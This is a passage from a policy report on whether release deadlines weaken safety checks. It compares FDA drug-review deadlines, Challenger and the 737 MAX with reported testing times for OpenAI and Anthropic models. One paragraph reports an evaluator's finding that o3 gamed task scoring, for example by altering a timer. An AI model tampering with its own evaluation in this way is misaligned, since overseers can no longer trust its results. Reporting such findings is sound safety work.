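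Investors may also encourage firms to make promises. Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007), in *New Product Preannouncements and Shareholder Value*, found that preannouncements by computer hardware and software firms raised shareholder value in the long run, but in the short run only when the firm gave specific details. Specific details also make it more obvious when a firm fails to deliver what it promised.

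Anthropic is a recent but imperfect counter-example. On 30 November 2026 it said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

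Anthropic hadn't publicly promised a date for the model, so investors had no broken promise to punish. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is also weak evidence. Investors had some warning, too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus described a safety-related training delay and cautioned that such measures could slow the company down and affect revenue. Investors probably punish a company less for stopping for safety reasons if it told them in advance that it might.

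### What people do under an impossible deadline

The model treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but the employees who do the testing also consider their own careers. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes a case from research by Robert Austin, then at Harvard Business School. A team writing software for a new factory was running late, so it took a shortcut that it knew would eventually crash the system. By then, the team's part in the failure would be less obvious. The software was installed on time but failed a few months later, and the unplanned shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

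Managers often add slack to the schedule to prevent shortcuts. In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, Austin argued that slack doesn't always protect quality, and that very aggressive deadlines can eliminate shortcuts. He reasoned that being late is embarrassing mainly when your colleagues are on time, so if everyone is usually late, people can admit it instead of taking shortcuts.

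Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, tested this with German software students in a two-player game. Each player has a probability *p* of getting an unrealistic deadline, and must then either report a delay or secretly take a shortcut. A player who reports a delay loses 4 points, but only if the other player is on time. A player who takes a shortcut loses at least 2 points, because bad software hurts everyone's reputation. If the other player always reports delays, that player is on time with probability 1 − *p*, so a player who reports a delay loses 4(1 − *p*) points on average. This is less than 2 when *p* is above one half, so shortcuts should then disappear.

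Shortcuts didn't disappear in either experiment. In the first, 48 students made abstract choices, and the share of unrealistic deadlines that led to a shortcut fell from 75% to 21% as *p* rose from 40% to 90%. In the second, 124 students did simple web-programming tasks, and the share fell only from 58% to 40%. Basten and colleagues conclude that the results support Austin's idea, although the threshold is higher than he predicted. But a higher *p* also means that more deadlines are unrealistic, so the total number of shortcuts can rise even when a smaller share of those deadlines leads to one.

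| Experiment | Chance of an unrealistic deadline | Shortcuts per unrealistic deadline | Shortcuts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract choices | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Abstract choices | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| Programming tasks | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| Programming tasks | 90% | 40% | 36% |

So when the tasks were real, the harshest schedule produced the most bad work. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity but lower quality under time pressure. Researchers most often saw the effect during quality assurance, the stage that includes testing.

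Austin's other recommendation, to keep the honest estimate of a finishing date separate from the deadline used to motivate staff, seems more useful for an AI developer. A company that announces its motivational deadline has turned it into a promise. If testers then cut corners without telling anyone, the product launches with less protection than the time spent testing would normally provide. In the model, shortcuts that halved *λ* would leave an expected loss of $70 million after 14 days, while managers believed it was $50 million.

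### Releasing first and fixing later

Software firms can also meet a date by shipping the product with its faults and repairing them afterwards. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) modelled this choice in *Sell First, Fix Later*. A firm pays once to develop a patch and can then distribute it to any number of customers for almost nothing. This gives it a reason to release a buggier product early and fix it when the market is larger.

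Patches make a tight promise much easier to keep. If they prevent half of the firm's expected loss, *A* falls to $50 million and the best testing time drops from 32 days to 18. A promise that leaves 14 days for testing then costs only $0.5 million to honour, so almost any missed-date cost is enough to make the firm keep it.

Even so, Arora and colleagues found that a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. That seems to contradict the 46-day result above, in which the firm releases too early. Part of the difference is that the 46-day result rests on the assumption that waiting harms nobody outside the firm. If users lose $1 million for each day of waiting, the best testing time for society falls to 32 days, which is what the firm would have chosen anyway. If they lose more, the firm tests for too long. A useful AI model may well be worth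 more to its users than to its developer, so longer testing isn't automatically better. The 14-day release is still too early, however, unless users' losses from waiting are very large.

In the 2003 working-paper version, Arora and colleagues added a second firm to the monopoly model. The firm offering customers more value always released earlier than a monopolist would. Its product had more bugs at first, but it spent more on patching.

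Most leading AI models run on computers that the developer controls or rents, much like software as a service. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) models a vendor of such software. In the model, this vendor releases earlier and with more defects than one whose customers run the software themselves, and it fixes a smaller proportion of those defects. It does this because it earns more profit that way, even though it bears more of the cost of defects.

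The developer of a hosted AI model can retrain it, add a filter, close an abusive account or withdraw the model, and every user gets the change at once. With ordinary software, users have to install the fix. Microsoft released a patch for a critical Windows flaw in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack struck more than 200,000 computers that didn't have it.

But even an instant patch can't take back instructions for making a weapon, recover stolen data, or fix a stolen copy of the model. Controlling who gets access first may help more with these harms. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model a developer whose system would help both attackers and the people defending computers against them. Releasing it to everyone at once can leave defenders struggling just to keep up, whereas giving it to defenders first creates a protective gap before the wider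 release. The developer has to weigh the benefit of that gap against the downsides of delaying the wider release. A promise of general availability on a fixed date would limit how long the gap could last.

Patches help least when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy the model and run it on their own machines. The developer can publish a safer version later but can't make people switch to it or delete the old one, and users can train the safeguards out of their copies.

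In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, planned for the following week, to allow more safety tests. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." The Decoder (2025) quotes the head of research, Aidan Clark, making the same point: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI released the model on 5 August (Fortune, 2025), about three weeks after the planned date. It gave the weights away, so each day of delay presumably cost it less revenue than delaying a paid model would have. Because it also couldn't recall the model after release, OpenAI had more reason to keep testing than a developer with a hosted product and paying customers waiting for it.

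## Have deadlines weakened safety checks in other industries?

Drug regulators, spaceflight managers and aircraft certifiers have all had to decide whether a product was safe enough as a deadline approached. Researchers have compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. For the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Boeing 737 MAX, the evidence comes from official inquiries. The investigators had internal documents and testimony, but they started from a disaster and had no comparison group.

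### Drug reviews against a clock

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug, and patients' groups and drug companies complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, companies would pay fees that the FDA would use to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency would aim to decide on nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments. For standard drugs it was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997.

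No law required the FDA to meet these deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that by missing them, the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for staff.

They measured how the deadlines changed the timing of approvals, using 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. The table gives their estimates of how likely the FDA was to approve a priority drug in a given month if it hadn't already, relative to a common baseline of 1.

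| Month of review | Before the 1992 law | With a six-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 17.5 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

With the deadline in force, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four, and 12 times as likely as in month eight. The drop after month six probably occurred because a late decision no longer counted towards the agency's annual target, which gave the FDA much less reason to hurry once a drug had missed its deadline. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak in approvals moved too, although the fall after month 10 wasn't statistically significant. That shift is hard to explain unless the deadline caused the peak.

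Patients did get drugs sooner. KFF Health News reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The deadlines weren't the only cause, since the fees also paid for more reviewers.

### Were the drugs approved at the deadline less safe?

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared new drugs approved in the two months before their review deadline with new drugs approved at other times. It looked for signs that the FDA had missed something, such as a withdrawal for safety reasons or a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. It also counted cases in which the manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug, which can happen for purely commercial reasons.

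FDA officials objected to the data, and the authors published a reanalysis. The 2012 study, which Carpenter led with different co-authors, addressed the same question again. It covered 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 and adjusted for the disease treated, the year of submission, priority status, the company's previous approvals and the number of existing drugs for the same disease.

| Later event | Odds ratio, 2008 study | Odds ratio, 2012 study |
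|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| At least one form discontinued | 3.3 | 1.5 (not significant) |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the two groups. Drugs approved just before the deadline also received about 70% more safety alerts, a figure we converted from the 2012 study's coefficient.

These numbers are large, but they are imprecise because safety withdrawals are rare. The standard error in the 2012 study implies a 95% confidence interval for withdrawals of roughly 1.5 to 32. If the FDA or the manufacturer withdraws 2% of drugs approved at other times, the central estimate implies that about 12% of drugs approved just before a deadline are withdrawn, and the interval runs from 3% to 39%.

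The FDA's side also disputed the second study. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, argues that it contains several clear data errors and leaves out obvious confounding variables. Nardinelli had also criticized the 2008 study. When the three reran the regressions with corrected data and extra variables, the relationship between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. That doesn't show that the deadlines were harmless. There were so few withdrawals that correcting a handful of entries could hide a real effect or remove a spurious one.

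A more basic problem is that the FDA may approve straightforward drugs early and need all the available time for difficult ones. Drugs approved at the deadline would then have had more safety problems anyway. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by matching similar drugs across the two groups, and by comparing deadline approvals with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992. Both checks supported their result. But matching can only account for characteristics that the researchers can observe, and the data don't include a reviewer's private doubts about a drug.

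A later study, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021), partly avoids this problem by using dates unrelated to the drug. It found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) reports that December accounts for about 20% of all approvals, compared with the roughly 8% expected if they were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially those that regulators had rushed most.

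No law or fee depended on those dates. Cohen and colleagues think regulators were trying to meet their own production targets before a natural break in the calendar. If they are right, an organisation can rush its safety checks even when it has made no commitment to anyone.

The deadlines clearly changed the timing of FDA drug approvals and probably made some approvals worse, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency's decisions, describes only a potential link between the deadlines and safety problems. Even a real increase in safety problems wouldn't settle whether the deadlines were a mistake, since some patients would have died waiting for a slower review. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have had a net benefit.

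### What reviewers skipped

The 2012 study also gives some evidence of which work suffered. FDA staff surveyed in 2003 by the inspector general of the US health department were mostly concerned about the end of the review. That is when the agency consults outside advisers about difficult applications and decides what the label will say about a drug's dangers and which patients shouldn't take it. The inspectors thought the deadlines encouraged a rush to finish labels.

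Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under the deadlines were significantly less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were also less likely to have had a committee review, but that result was significant in only one of their two models. These meetings seem to matter for labels, since all 26 that they examined from 2008 included discussion of the label, and the discussion was cursory in only two.

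The company has finished its clinical trials by this stage, so the deadline did not change the amount of evidence about the drug, but it reduced the time for debating what that evidence meant and for telling doctors.

### The shuttle's flight rate

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint that rubber O-rings were meant to seal in one of the booster rockets. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, devoted a chapter of its report to the pressures that had built up in the years before.

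NASA had advertised the shuttle as a way to make spaceflight "routine and economical". More flights a year would make each one cheaper, so the agency announced ambitious totals. One early plan called for a launch every week. In 1985 NASA was projecting 24 flights a year by 1990, although the nine it flew in 1985 strained the system. The commissioners doubted that NASA could have managed the 15 scheduled for 1986.

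Those projections were preannouncements, and NASA had also made customer commitments to the companies and governments whose satellites it carried. The Rogers Commission found that these commitments became a requirement to launch a certain number of flights each year on time, and that this requirement "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns".

The commitments were rather one-sided. Customers occasionally asked to change their launch dates because of technical problems, financial problems or a change in the market. NASA generally agreed and never charged the penalties its contracts allowed. When the owner of one Westar satellite asked to move its launch from December 1985 to March 1986, the move changed the cargo of four flights.

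A late change created a lot of extra work because teams did much of the preparation in sequence. NASA fixed the date and main cargo 15 months before launch, the detailed design at about eight months and the crew's schedule at five. Later changes forced teams to repeat finished work, which made the next team start late. Between missions 41-C and 51-L (*Challenger*'s last flight), more than 20% of major changes came in the final five months before launch. A change at that stage could raise the resources needed by about 30%, and extra resources didn't help with steps that had to be done in order.

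Crew training was the last step, so delays in earlier steps left less time for it. NASA had two simulators, enough for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. By January 1986, its forecasts showed that crews on later flights would have much less training time than they needed. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield told investigators that, for the first time, somebody was going to have to insist on delaying a launch.

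The schedule affected the hardware and the ground staff too. NASA had put off buying spare parts, and had only 65% of the stock it needed when the inventory should have been complete. Technicians preparing *Challenger* took 45 parts from other shuttles, which increased the risk of damage to *Challenger* and the shuttles they took parts from. Many contract employees at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned launch.

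The most direct parallel with pre-release testing is how NASA handled data from earlier flights. It held the formal readiness review for *Challenger* while the previous mission, 61-C, was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining 61-C's recovered boosters and reported erosion of an O-ring in one of the joints. *Challenger* launched nine days after that report, so NASA had time to act on the finding, but the review meant to consider such findings was already over.

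### What the commission concluded about the launch

After the accident, the press reported rumours that somebody outside NASA had pushed for the launch, perhaps so that the crew could speak live during the president's State of the Union address. The Rogers Commission questioned under oath everyone who had a key role in the decision. It found no evidence for the rumours and concluded that NASA officials had made the decision alone, without outside pressure.

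The Rogers Commission still called the decision to launch Challenger flawed. It found that the people who approved the launch didn't know about the recent history of O-ring problems. They also didn't know that Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, or that its engineers still objected after their managers reversed that advice. The commission thought the officials very probably would not have launched if they had known all the facts. It also noted that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference with Thiokol the night before, and that the team that ran the countdown had none either.

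The *Challenger* commissioners showed that NASA's schedule had weakened training, the supply of spare parts and the analysis of earlier flights. They did not find that a promise to a customer made anyone approve this particular launch, so people who sometimes cite *Challenger* as proof that a deadline caused a disaster go further than the findings. The finding about outside pressure doesn't rule out the schedule as a cause, because NASA had set the schedule itself.

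Schedule pressure on a safety decision is clearer in the next planned missions. Two spacecraft were due to launch in May 1986 on Centaur boosters, whose volatile fuel worried safety reviewers. If they missed that launch period, they would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. NASA granted several safety waivers and left out improvements planned for a later military version. After *Challenger*, it allotted more than $75 million to add safety improvements to the two boosters. The deadline can't fully explain the change, because the accident had also made everyone more cautious.

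### The 737 MAX and the price of extra training

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with more efficient engines, about five years before it entered service. Boeing responded by putting larger engines on the 737, which regulators had first certified in 1967, rather than designing a new aircraft. The larger engines affected the stability of the new version, the 737 MAX, in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

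On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta. The pilots counteracted it more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea. A similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The main account of how the model was certified is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

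The investigators found that competition with the A320neo put Boeing under tremendous financial pressure. Its efforts to cut costs, keep the programme on schedule and avoid slowing the production line put passengers at risk in several instances. Airlines had also ordered the aircraft long before it was finished. Lion Air signed for 201 in November 2011, more than five years before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the design.

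A contract with Southwest Airlines gave Boeing a more specific incentive. Southwest already flew the previous generation of 737s and didn't want to take its pilots off the schedule for simulator sessions. According to the House report, as quoted by AirInsight, terms signed in December 2011 required Boeing to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA made pilots moving to the MAX train in a simulator. CBS News puts Boeing's total exposure under the contract at up to $400 million.

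This term tied Boeing's costs to a decision by the safety regulator, not to a delivery date, so more time for testing would not have reduced the pressure. Any test that persuaded the FAA that pilots needed simulator training would have cost Boeing the money, whenever the result arrived.

Boeing's treatment of MCAS fits that incentive. A June 2013 company email records a plan to describe the software as part of an existing function, in order to avoid tougher certification and effects on pilot training. Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016 and, within hours of getting approval for the redesign, asked the FAA for permission to remove the system from the flight crew's manual. The FAA agreed. Most pilots didn't know MCAS existed until after the first crash.

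Boeing's own employees had seen the danger. In a simulator, a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots react within four seconds. In 2016, other employees asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received bad data from its sensor, both of which happened in each crash.

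Boeing had already run the tests that mattered, and more days of testing might not have helped unless somebody acted on the results. Boeing didn't tell the FAA what the test pilot had found, and the law didn't require it to. Some of the people who knew about the problems were "authorized representatives", Boeing employees whom the FAA allows to check designs on its behalf. One of them raised concerns inside the company but not with the FAA.

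The documents directly link Boeing's wish to avoid pilot training to how it described MCAS to regulators. There is weaker evidence that this wish explains the worst design choice, letting MCAS act on data from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributes that choice mainly to bad assumptions about how pilots would cope. It also describes failures that had little to do with Boeing's deadlines. For example, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft the day before the Lion Air crash. They survived because a third pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening, but the captain didn't record how they had solved it.

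We should also be careful about generalising from a disaster, because a crash inquiry can show how safety checks failed under commercial pressure in one case, but not how often they work. According to FAA figures in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*, deaths per passenger in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. Manufacturers had delivery dates and rivals throughout that period.

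### What the crashes cost Boeing

Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months in the United States, and longer in some other countries. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. It agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines, and met certain conditions. The department later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, but then asked for the case to be dismissed. A judge granted the request in November 2025, before the case reached trial, while making clear that he disagreed (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*).

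A further $444.5 million, or about $1.3 million per victim, will go to the estates of the people killed. That total is close to the $400 million that Boeing might have lost on the Southwest contract. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reports that payments were about to begin in September 2026, more than seven years after the second crash. Families have also sued separately, and an Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of one victim, a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

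Lawsuits by investors and customers have taken longer. Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case* reports that a federal appeals court reversed a ruling that had let shareholders sue Boeing as a group for allegedly concealing safety problems. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* covers a claim by subsidiaries of Norwegian Air that Boeing won their order by overstating the aircraft's safety. The parties in that suit were still gathering evidence in the summer of 2026.

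The grounding and settlements cost Boeing far more than the $400 million discount. But when Boeing was deciding what to tell the FAA, the discount was a definite sum in a signed contract, while a crash was a remote possibility.

Congress changed the certification rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about a design, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the individual employees who check designs on its behalf, and the law prohibits a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with their work. These changes address the missing disclosure and the conflict of interest. An airline could still ask for a contract like Southwest's, but Boeing would find it harder to protect the price by withholding safety information.

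### How closely do these cases resemble AI testing?

| | New drugs | Space shuttle | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the date | Congress, after a bargain with the FDA and drug companies | NASA | Boeing, in response to Airbus and its own customers |
| Who could stop the release | The FDA | NASA managers | The FAA, or Boeing itself |
| What was lost | Advice from outside experts and time to write the label | O-ring findings and engineers' objections | Simulator results and the pilots' knowledge of MCAS |

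The drug studies have the best data, but their deadlines are the least like those in AI because they bound the regulator. The drug company could keep testing for as long as it wanted before it submitted its application. An AI developer usually has no regulator to wait for. It sets the release date, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. When a model is running late, the developer therefore has less time to gather evidence as well as to discuss it, so a deadline might do more damage than it did at the FDA.

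The FDA could also meet its deadline by rejecting a drug. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a rejection sends the work back to the company at little risk to the agency's reputation. An AI developer that has publicly promised a model would break that promise by deciding not to release it.

In other ways, the drug case is a good comparison for AI. The last steps before a drug's approval, consulting outsiders and writing warnings, closely resemble third-party evaluation and setting a model's safeguards. These steps are easy to cut short because they come after everything else. The fees are a complication, but they also suggest adding staff as a remedy. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The safety problems Carpenter and colleagues found, if real, appeared despite that growth.

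NASA is closer to an AI developer because the same organisation sold the flights, set the schedule and decided whether to launch. Its launches also came in a steady series, each due before engineers had fully analysed the last. A developer that releases a new model every few months could easily approve one while still investigating incidents with its predecessor. Unlike NASA, which couldn't repair a shuttle in flight, a developer can restrict or withdraw a hosted model within hours. This makes an early release less dangerous but also more tempting.

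Boeing is the closest comparison for an AI company with a powerful rival and large customers. The MAX took more than five years to go from first orders to certification, so the safety work didn't have to fit into a ten-day window. The problem was that Boeing had a financial reason not to learn, or not to tell others, that the plane needed more precautions. An AI developer would have the same incentive if a customer could pay less for a model whenever safety tests led to tighter restrictions on its use, and moving the launch date wouldn't remove it.

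## Have launch dates shortened safety testing at AI developers?

Nobody has investigated an AI launch as thoroughly as the Rogers Commission investigated *Challenger*, and there is no dataset on AI releases like the one on FDA approvals. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed employees and outside testers, along with the companies' replies and a few dates in system cards. Nearly all of it concerns OpenAI, but that may only be because OpenAI's staff talk to journalists more, so the lack of reports about other developers doesn't show that they test for longer.

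A launch date shortens testing only if the company would otherwise have tested for longer. Outsiders can't observe that, but they can look at the order of events. If the company fixed the date before testers had the model, the date may have limited the testing. If the company made its promise after testing had begun, the promise can't have delayed the start, but it may still have forced testers to finish early.

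### GPT-4o: a week of tests before a fixed launch

OpenAI released its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024. Two months later, members of its safety team told the Washington Post that the company had compressed safety testing into one week to meet the launch date. According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024), which retells the Post's story, OpenAI had begun "dry runs" only weeks before the launch and warned its Safety Advisory Group that there would be limited time to analyse the results. A member of the team that tests for severe risks called the schedule "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its whole approach.

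OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In the statement quoted by the Washington Examiner, she doesn't dispute the one-week figure. She also said OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. If a company knows which parts of a product are riskiest, it can keep its launch date and test those parts for longer by holding them back.

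OpenAI kept to the launch date, but the date doesn't seem to have come from a public promise. OpenAI posted on 10 May that it would stream some product updates on 13 May. If the tests took a week and finished before the launch, they had probably begun before that post, so the schedule must have been based on an internal launch date. Google's annual developer conference opened on 14 May, and OpenAI may have chosen its date to launch first, but that is a guess based on the dates.

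The GPT-4o launch is still the best evidence that a launch date cut testing short, because people on the safety team gave the date as the reason. We don't know how long they had originally planned to test, or what they would have found with more time. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who resigned after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was describing several years at the company, not just the week of GPT-4o testing. The later lawsuits over GPT-4o don't settle the question either, since another week of testing for severe risks might have revealed nothing about how the model affected vulnerable users.

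### o3: shown in December, released in April

OpenAI announced benchmark scores for its next major model, o3, almost four months before releasing it, so o3 is a good test of whether announcing a model's capabilities early leads a developer to rush its release.

OpenAI presented o3's scores in a livestream on 20 December 2024. The programmer Simon Willison noted at the time that o3 had reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at its most expensive setting. The best score for its predecessor, o1, was 32%. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test on which existing products scored less than 2%.

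According to *OpenAI o3 Released* (Lam, 2025), OpenAI planned to launch o3 in early 2025 but then changed its plans. On 4 April, Altman promised o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, in "a couple of weeks". OpenAI released both on 16 April.

A week after Altman's promise, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate OpenAI's models. Testers had worked on GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter and described the tests as less thorough and short of resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the change "reckless", and some researchers said OpenAI was no longer rigorously testing whether its models could help with biological weapons, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

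OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety and pointed to automated tools and tests on near-final models. Both could save time without making the tests worse, as long as the near-final model closely resembled the released one.

METR had somewhat longer than "days" to test o3. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini puts METR's work on earlier checkpoints at 15 days. The Decoder describes it as a three-week evaluation, which would match if OpenAI was counting working days. METR had received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 only a week before that model's release in February 2025, as it noted at the time, so its testing time had at least doubled in seven weeks. Even so, METR suggested that it hadn't had much time to test o3, according to *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, a TechCrunch article reposted by Nana Bianca.

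| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI shows o3's scores |
| 2 April 2025 at the latest | METR starts testing (inferred from the 15 days) |
| 4 April | Altman promises a release in "a couple of weeks" |
| 11 April | The Financial Times reports that testers get only days |
| 16 April | OpenAI releases o3 and METR publishes its results |

The December claim didn't lead to a quick release, since 117 days passed before anyone could buy the model. METR started its tests before Altman named a date, so his promise can't explain why METR started so late. The promise may have stopped METR from testing for longer, or Altman may have named a date because he already knew when the tests would finish.

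The people who spoke to the Financial Times gave a different reason. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, they thought OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. These sources were well placed to know how many days testers had, but they may have known less about why the company's leaders chose the date.

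The contrast between six months for GPT-4 and a few days for o3 is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on when counting starts. The o3 that OpenAI released was a different version from the one it showed in December, so counting from December would be too generous in giving o3 almost four months of potential testing time. The December mathematics score was probably an upper limit that the public model didn't reach, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. But the six months for GPT-4 may also include early versions, in which case a fair comparison would use a figure longer than a few days for o3.

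METR did find an important problem in its 15 days: o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one task, where it had to make a piece of software run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer so that its program appeared faster than it was. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but warned that the model's outputs might not reveal it if it were. Detecting this reliably would probably require examining the model's internal reasoning, so more days of the same tests wouldn't have been enough.

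### GPT-5.2 and the response to Gemini 3

Google released its Gemini 3 model in mid-November 2025, and its strong scores worried OpenAI. On 1 December Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". He moved people and computing power to improving ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising plans. He also wrote that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that the model beat Gemini 3 in internal evaluations (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). The memo reached the press within a day, making the internal release target public.

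OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, within the promised week and less than a month after GPT-5.1. Some press reports claimed that OpenAI had brought the launch forward because of Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't why the model came out that week, and that the company had been building it for many months.

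OpenAI's executives also said that selected customers, including Shopify, Zoom and the legal start-up Harvey, had already had the model for "several weeks". Kahn (2025) infers in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that the model must have been complete before the code red.

This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 in a hurry after the memo, but weaker evidence about the launch date. Gemini 3 came out about 23 days before GPT-5.2, so if "several weeks" meant three, the customers received the model after Gemini 3 came out. A company can also spend months on a model and then release it a week earlier than planned. Simo specifically denied that the code red had determined the week of the release, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the original schedule.

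We also can't tell from the customers' trial how long safety testers had. Companies like Shopify and Zoom want to know whether a model does their work well and have little reason to check whether it could help someone build a weapon. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols, and that GPT-5.2 was safer on almost every measure, including how it responds to users at risk of self-harm. In Kahn's account, neither Simo nor her colleagues said how many days safety testing lasted. OpenAI faced pressure from a rival and had promised a release in a particular week, but there is no direct evidence that it shortened safety testing.

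### Testing times in 2026

Outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now got days instead of weeks for testing. They didn't name the models or developers, so nobody can compare their accounts with launch dates.

In its September 2026 summary, METR (2026) reported that it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days through an API (a connection that lets software send requests to a model). METR called the evaluation preliminary. It used five tasks to judge whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research, and it didn't assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own risk thresholds.

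| Model | Who tested it | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Testers in the Financial Times account | Six months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | OpenAI's safety team | One week |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | One week |
| o3 (April 2025) | Staff and outside groups in the Financial Times account | Days |
| o3 (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or three weeks |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |

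METR's own figures don't show a steady decline in testing time. It had one week in early 2025, two or three weeks that spring, and two weeks in the autumn of 2026. Three models from two developers are too few to establish a trend. METR is also one of the best-known evaluators, so smaller organisations may get worse terms.

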